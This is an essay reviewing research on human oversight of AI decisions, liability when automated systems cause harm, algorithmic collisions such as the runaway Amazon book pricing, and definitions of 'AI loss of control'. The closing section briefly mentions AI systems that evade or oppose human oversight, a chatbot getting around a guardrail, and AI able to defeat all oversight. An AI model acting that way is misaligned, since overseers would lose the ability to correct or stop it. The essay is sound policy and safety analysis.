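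But the case is good evidence only for sharing the blame, since the operator was also at fault. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning from the car. Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for supervisors who are provably malicious or seriously negligent, and looking at a phone in a moving test car might well qualify. They say designers must also build in protections against bad supervisors.

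### What European law requires

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Under Article 22, a company needs the person's explicit consent or another specific justification, and must let them ask for human intervention and contest the result. The company can avoid these duties by giving a human a meaningful part in the decision, which Chiodo and colleagues read as requiring at least an endpoint action.

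Their test case is SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks. Officially, the banks decided who got a loan, but they relied so heavily on the scores that in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues say that this endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring, and that SCHUFA violated Article 22. Baum and Laux describe the ruling more narrowly, as holding that producing a credit score *can* be an automated decision. Their description is safer because a scoring company might still have a valid justification.

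The SCHUFA case also shows a problem with the formal account. A bank could always have refused a loan to someone with a good score, so by definition its decision was a real query. The banks went wrong by answering it mechanically, accepting people above a threshold and rejecting those below. The number of real queries depends on the program's design, so it doesn't show whether the people using the program are rubber-stamping its output.

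Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction would have helped. The system could have asked the bank whether an applicant's postcode was relevant, or what to use in place of a missing credit history. Answering such questions takes more thought than approving a single score. They concede, though, that a bank might find a way to answer them by rule as well.

Asking people more questions can also make them less careful. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, often ask users for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to research on "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that supervisors need. Permission requests are a poor way to involve people, and a question that takes some thought may hold their attention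 better. Still, a company that adds questions without giving supervisors more time could easily make its oversight worse.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk. Chiodo and colleagues want official guidance on both laws to name the three set-ups and recommend involved interaction, but Baum and Laux think Article 14 calls for a switch, someone outside the process who is ready to intervene. A person who answers the system's questions all day is helping to run the process and may lose the detachment needed to judge it. Baum and Laux accept that one person sometimes has to do both jobs, and suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level.

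Regulators still have time to settle this. The high-risk rules were due to cover uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The opening recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite late technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October.

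### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often a person and a program exchange questions and answers, the easier it is to explain what went into the decision, but the harder it is to say whose contribution caused any harm. When the person only gives a single approval at the end, their part is obvious but the rest of the process is opaque. They call this trade-off "unavoidable" and worry that it creates responsibility gaps, where no person can readily be held responsible for a harm.

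The paper argues for a trade-off between explainability and responsibility but doesn't prove it. Its formal part defines neither term, and the argument comes later, in prose. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much an investigator can reconstruct afterwards.

Good records would help a lot in tracing a person's influence. Chiodo and colleagues argue that even a full log may not reveal it, because each answer changes what the program does next and each question changes how the person sees the case. But an oracle machine, as they define it, is deterministic, so an investigator who has the program, the input and the answers can run it again with one answer changed.

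Suppose a lender's system asks a clerk three fixed yes-or-no questions, gets the answers yes, no and yes, and refuses the loan. An investigator runs it three more times, changing a different one of the original answers each time. If the applicant gets the loan only when the second answer changes, that answer made the difference. With 20 fixed questions, the investigator could test all 1,048,576 combinations. Testing that many is often feasible for a computer but not for a driver choosing a route.

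This doesn't always work. When the questions depend on earlier answers, changing an early answer can lead to questions the clerk never saw, and the investigator has to guess what the clerk would have said. Many AI systems also choose partly at random, so the log would have to include the random choices too. Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" is therefore too strong, because it is a serious problem for long, open-ended exchanges but a much smaller one for short or fixed ones.

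The other half of the trade-off, that simple set-ups make responsibility clear, is also doubtful. By the paper's classification, the Uber car was trivial monitoring, yet Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five categories. A simple set-up shows what the supervisor did but not who deserves the blame, and people who confuse the two are likely to create a moral crumple zone. Likewise, if the second question put to the clerk was about the applicant's postcode and the clerk answered it honestly, the fault lies with whoever decided to ask it.

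### Sharing the liability

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts borrow from British asbestos cases when nobody can trace the cause of a harm. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several jobs developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. A single fibre can cause it, so no one could prove which employer was to blame. The courts held that every employer who had "materially increased the risk of harm" could be liable. In 2006 the House of Lords confirmed that judges could divide the damages by exposure, so that an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure time paid 30%. Parliament changed the rule the same year so that a worker could claim the full amount from one employer, who could seek contributions from the others.

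Applied to AI, this could make a company liable for overworking its supervisors, or for using badly biased training data, without proof that either caused the particular harm. The analogy is weakest on how to divide liability. Asbestos exposure can be measured in time, but there is no obvious way to weigh a distracted operator against software that doesn't recognise jaywalkers. Parliament's version suits AI better, because the victim gets paid first and the companies argue about their shares of the liability afterwards. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that some legal scholars object to the asbestos rulings because the judges relied on public policy more than legal principle.

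To prevent failures, they also advise designers to state which set-up they are building, aim for more than trivial monitoring if possible, and expect no more of supervisors than they can do. They warn against adding a human to an existing workflow as an afterthought, a mistake that good integrators could help to avoid. Regulators should write guidelines that distinguish between set-ups, and should stop supervisors from becoming moral crumple zones. The advice about realistic expectations may be the most useful, since a warning 0.2 seconds before a crash gives a supervisor too little time to respond in any type of set-up.

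Changing the law may not change whom people blame. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments in which 780 participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave a hospital patient low priority, after which the patient died. Participants assigned blame in almost the same way whether the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions (a gate) or could only step in when necessary (a switch), a distinction that is very important to Baum and Laux. When the hospital had designed its controls badly, participants put somewhat more blame on the IT staff and the board, but no less on the nurse.

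Supervisors' own sense of responsibility follows a different pattern. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies they saw six possible actions, and an AI system let them choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People who could only accept or reject a single action felt less responsible than the others, and there was no difference between those with two, four or six actions. This fits the formal distinction between trivial monitoring and a real query quite well, though the participants were not experts and nothing real was at stake. All groups held the developer responsible to the same degree, so the people who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer.

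## Harms from interacting systems and the loss of human control

Some harms appear only when two systems interact, so a developer who tests just one of them will not find the problem. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, use the term "algorithmic collision" for cases where separately built algorithms interact and cause harm that their makers did not foresee. They describe the work, which they revised in 2026, as an early concept paper.

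One of them saw something similar at a dinner party. The host came from a culture in which a guest's plate should never be empty, and the guest from one in which it is rude to leave food. The guest kept eating and the host kept serving until the author explained each person's custom to the other.

### A book for $23 million

In 2011 two Amazon sellers were the only ones offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics book that cost about $35 second-hand. Both used software to set their prices. Chiodo gives the two rules in the *Primer*:

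- Seller A charged 0.9983 times seller B's price, to be slightly cheaper.
- Seller B charged 1.270589 times seller A's price. B presumably didn't have the book and meant to buy A's copy and resell it, relying on a better seller rating.

Suppose B's price is *p*. A sets its price at 0.9983*p*, and B responds with 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.268*p*. Each round raises the price by nearly 27%, so after *n* rounds it is 1.268ⁿ times the starting price. Going from $35 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 takes between 56 and 57 rounds, or about eight weeks at one round a day. Chiodo and Müller point out that at ten rounds a second, a $20 book would pass $2 million in under five seconds.

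Each rule works when tested alone. If a rival's price stays at $35, A settles at $34.94 and B at $44.47, and neither moves again. But when the two rules respond to each other, prices grow without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Neither developer could calculate that product without knowing the other's multiplier, which a competitor has no reason to publish.

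This complicates a duty based on foresight but doesn't rule it out. Chiodo says that neither seller considered that the other algorithm might exist, but a careful developer could have. If B's developer had tested the rule against a copy of itself, the test price would have risen by 61% a round. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* quotes Michael Eisen, who watched the price climb day by day, as saying that the algorithms lacked "a built-in sanity check". A ceiling of $500 would have stopped the spiral whatever the other seller did. Eventually someone at seller A noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and B's software followed with $134.97.

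The ginger beer manufacturer had to keep foreign bodies out of the bottle, which did not require predicting a snail. Likewise, a developer can limit what their own algorithm will do even if they cannot predict the other one. Setting such a limit is easy for the price of a book but much harder for a self-driving car, because swerving is sometimes the right thing to do. Chiodo and Müller imagine two cars from different manufacturers, both trained mostly on roads full of human drivers, that meet head-on and swerve into each other.

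### Fast and slow collisions

Their other examples vary in how well they fit. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was clearly a collision. A trader placed large orders that he intended to cancel, and automated trading systems reacted to the orders and then to one another. US share indices fell by about 9% and almost fully recovered within 36 minutes. The trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, fits less well, because all the software was its own and the cause was a technician who forgot to copy new code to a server. In the hypothetical electricity example, several suppliers each calculate that 2 a.m. is the quietest time of night, and they all switch on their customers' car chargers at once.

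A collision can also be too slow for anyone to notice. Generative AI models that learn from other models' output become less varied and less coherent, which researchers call model collapse, and AI-generated text is now filling the web pages that companies collect for training. Chiodo and Müller, drawing on an earlier paper they wrote with John Burden and others, argue that only companies that collected their data before 2022 have clean data, so new companies can't compete. This seems too strong, because public archives such as Common Crawl hold web pages from before 2022, and companies founded in 2023, such as xAI, have trained competitive models.

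Collisions differ from collusion, in which algorithms keep prices high and the sellers profit. US antitrust law lets human sellers match one another's prices as long as they make no agreement. Sethi (2026) argues in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the reasons for this leniency do not apply to algorithms. Antitrust law would not have helped with the fly book, because no customer would pay the price and so the sellers did not profit from it.

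### Registers, licences and automatic shutoffs

Chiodo and Müller propose three measures, which place duties on different people.

Operators of large or risky systems would list in a register what each system does, where it runs and who controls it. Companies would object to revealing trade secrets, so an entry might contain little more than the fact that a car drives itself. Smaller firms would not have to register, and any sensible threshold would have exempted the two booksellers. Exempt firms could still look up what the larger ones were running.

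Developers and deployers would need a licence, as individuals or through their companies. They would have to pass a test on safe development and could lose the licence if their work caused harm. Chiodo and Müller think licences would be cheap enough to require even outside high-risk fields. That probably underestimates the cost, because many people write software, some of them as a hobby or in countries with no such rule. A regulator would also have to decide whether a bookseller who buys a pricing tool from a specialist vendor and types in a multiplier is a deployer.

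Operators would also have to build in a mechanism that automatically shuts the system down, or at least slows it, when its behaviour suddenly changes. Knight Capital traded about $29 million a minute during its 45-minute malfunction, and Chiodo and Müller suggest that a cut-off at $1 million a minute could have saved the company. This is the best of the three proposals because it works even if the operator knows nothing about the other algorithm, and only one of the two parties needs it. But a shutoff is itself an algorithm that can interact with others. If many trading firms' systems stopped buying at the same sudden fall, the price would fall further. A car also can't safely switch itself off on a motorway.

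Chiodo and Müller support the package with arithmetic. Among *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 systems make 190 pairs and 10 make 45. They conclude that dealing with 70% of systems would deal with 91% of collisions, since neither system would have been dealt with in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of pairs. This assumes that a pair is safe once one of its members is. That may be true of a shutoff, but listing a system in a register does not change what it does. The calculation also treats all pairs as equally dangerous, although most systems will never interact.

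### Regulating by impact

In *Regulating AI* (2024), Chiodo, Grosse Ruse-Khan and colleagues had already proposed sorting AI along two axes, by the size of its impact and the size of the team behind it. Regulators are unlikely to keep track of small systems, so the paper recommends strict liability for them, under which operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. For big systems it recommends constant monitoring. People would test random samples of what the system does, and the operator would collect penalty points, ideally before the harm became widespread. The rules would depend on what a system does rather than how it works.

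Random sampling is a good way to find systematic harm. If one in every thousand of a chatbot's answers is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Sampling is no use against a flash crash, and Chiodo and Müller accept that human monitoring of this kind cannot contain a rapid escalation by itself.

The EU adopted its AI Act two months after the paper first appeared, and has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Act imposes duties and fines but does not create strict liability for harm. *Regulating AI* concludes that existing law can address part of the problem and that lawmakers should consider more tailored rules. Some of the law has moved in the paper's direction. In October 2024 the EU extended its no-fault product liability rules to software, though a claimant must still show a defect. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*,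 Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite a recent German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results. The court held that a company that designs, trains and runs an AI system is liable for damage caused by new statements the system generates. This liability, too, falls on the company rather than its engineers.

### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Coleman Snell, is mainly about the broader question of what people lose when they lose control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, or winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating. The definition does not require power over anything else. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook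 will still go hungry.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. Each can fail when AI-generated papers flood a scientific journal, though Chin and colleagues use such papers to illustrate only requisite variety.

1. **Setting and resetting goals.** The journal wants to publish sound research, and to that end it wants experts to review every submission. If submissions triple, it may have to drop the second goal to keep the first. The preprint server arXiv did something similar in October 2025, when its computer science section stopped considering survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review.
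2. **A working control loop.** The journal has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision, over and over. Editors judge a paper partly by how well it is written. That tells them little once a model can write fluently about results nobody obtained, so even careful editors make bad decisions.
3. **Requisite variety.** This is the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heating system lacks it if it cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard. Suppose an author can generate a paper in ten minutes and a reviewer needs five hours to find out what is wrong with it. One author can then keep 30 reviewers busy.
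4. **Aligned goals.** The journal needs sound papers, but its authors need publications to get jobs. A reviewer who has a model write the review meets the deadline and defeats the purpose.

The journal can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since every model did what its user asked. It is also hard to name a developer who failed in a duty, because a tool that helps with good papers also helps with worthless ones. Most of the remedies are up to journals and to employers who count publications.

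Chin and colleagues also use this scheme to classify the Amazon sellers' case as a failure of alignment. The marketplace existed to sell books, but the two sellers' rules together made a sale impossible.

### Individuals, groups and humanity

The paper applies the four requirements at three scales. For individuals, it cites randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On a fractions test, they solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This is evidence of a short-term effect, and the surprise of losing the assistant may explain part of it. Chin and colleagues accept that losing a skill can be harmless if people gain better ones, just as few people now need to light a fire by rubbing sticks together. They suggest public education modelled on Australia's SunSmart campaign against skin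 cancer.

Their examples of groups include Klarna, a payments company whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The company cut staff, found that service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and started hiring again. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to promote an AI system step by step, as they would an employee, and to demote it when it does worse than the people it replaced. This only works if the organisation keeps some of those people.

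The paper's approach is hardest to apply to humanity as a whole. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the enterprise market for access to language models in late 2025, so one fault could affect a large part of the economy at once. The paper proposes obligations that grow with a company's importance, like those for the largest banks. But it says that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Without such objectives, it is difficult to say when humanity has failed. The approach works better where states act together. The paper's best example is the ozone layer, which began to recover after scientists detected the thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible.

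### Is a missed train a loss of control?

Most writers on AI use the phrase "loss of control" differently. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which applies it to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It also draws on the Safety Report's distinction between *active* loss of control, in which an AI system evades or opposes human oversight, and *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind competitors.

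Loss of control usually means that people lose control of the AI, but Chin and colleagues use it to mean that people lose control of their own affairs. The two meanings overlap, because passive loss of control is close to what Chin and colleagues describe.

Chin and colleagues say that people lose control all the time, for example when they miss trains. Because the term covers everything from a missed train to the end of humanity, they say one must always ask who has lost control, at what level, and whether they can recover. Someone who misses the nine o'clock train and takes the next one has failed at a small goal but can still achieve the larger one. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened more than that. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers would probably have reached New York, though late.

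This is a reasonable defence, partly because narrower definitions have the same problem. *Signals in the Noise* notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss of control. It describes a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with three bands: harm below the level of national consequences, severe damage that is hard but not impossible to contain, and maximally severe, permanent damage. A government could base a reporting rule on those bands, but not easily on the definition from Chin and colleagues, which leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to be settled case by case and sets no thresholds for level or recovery.

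The train is also a bad example by their own definition, which requires reliable success, not success every time. A commuter who catches 95 trains out of 100 is still in control of getting to work.

Recovery also requires people who are still able to act. Chin and colleagues concede that their approach does not cover AI able to defeat all human oversight, because stronger human institutions could not then preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. Their framework can describe that case as a disturbance too great for any human capacity, but fallback plans, gradual adoption and a wider choice of suppliers all assume that people can still intervene. Preventing such a loss of control would mean constraining the AI itself, which is the subject of the research that Chin and colleagues want to complement.
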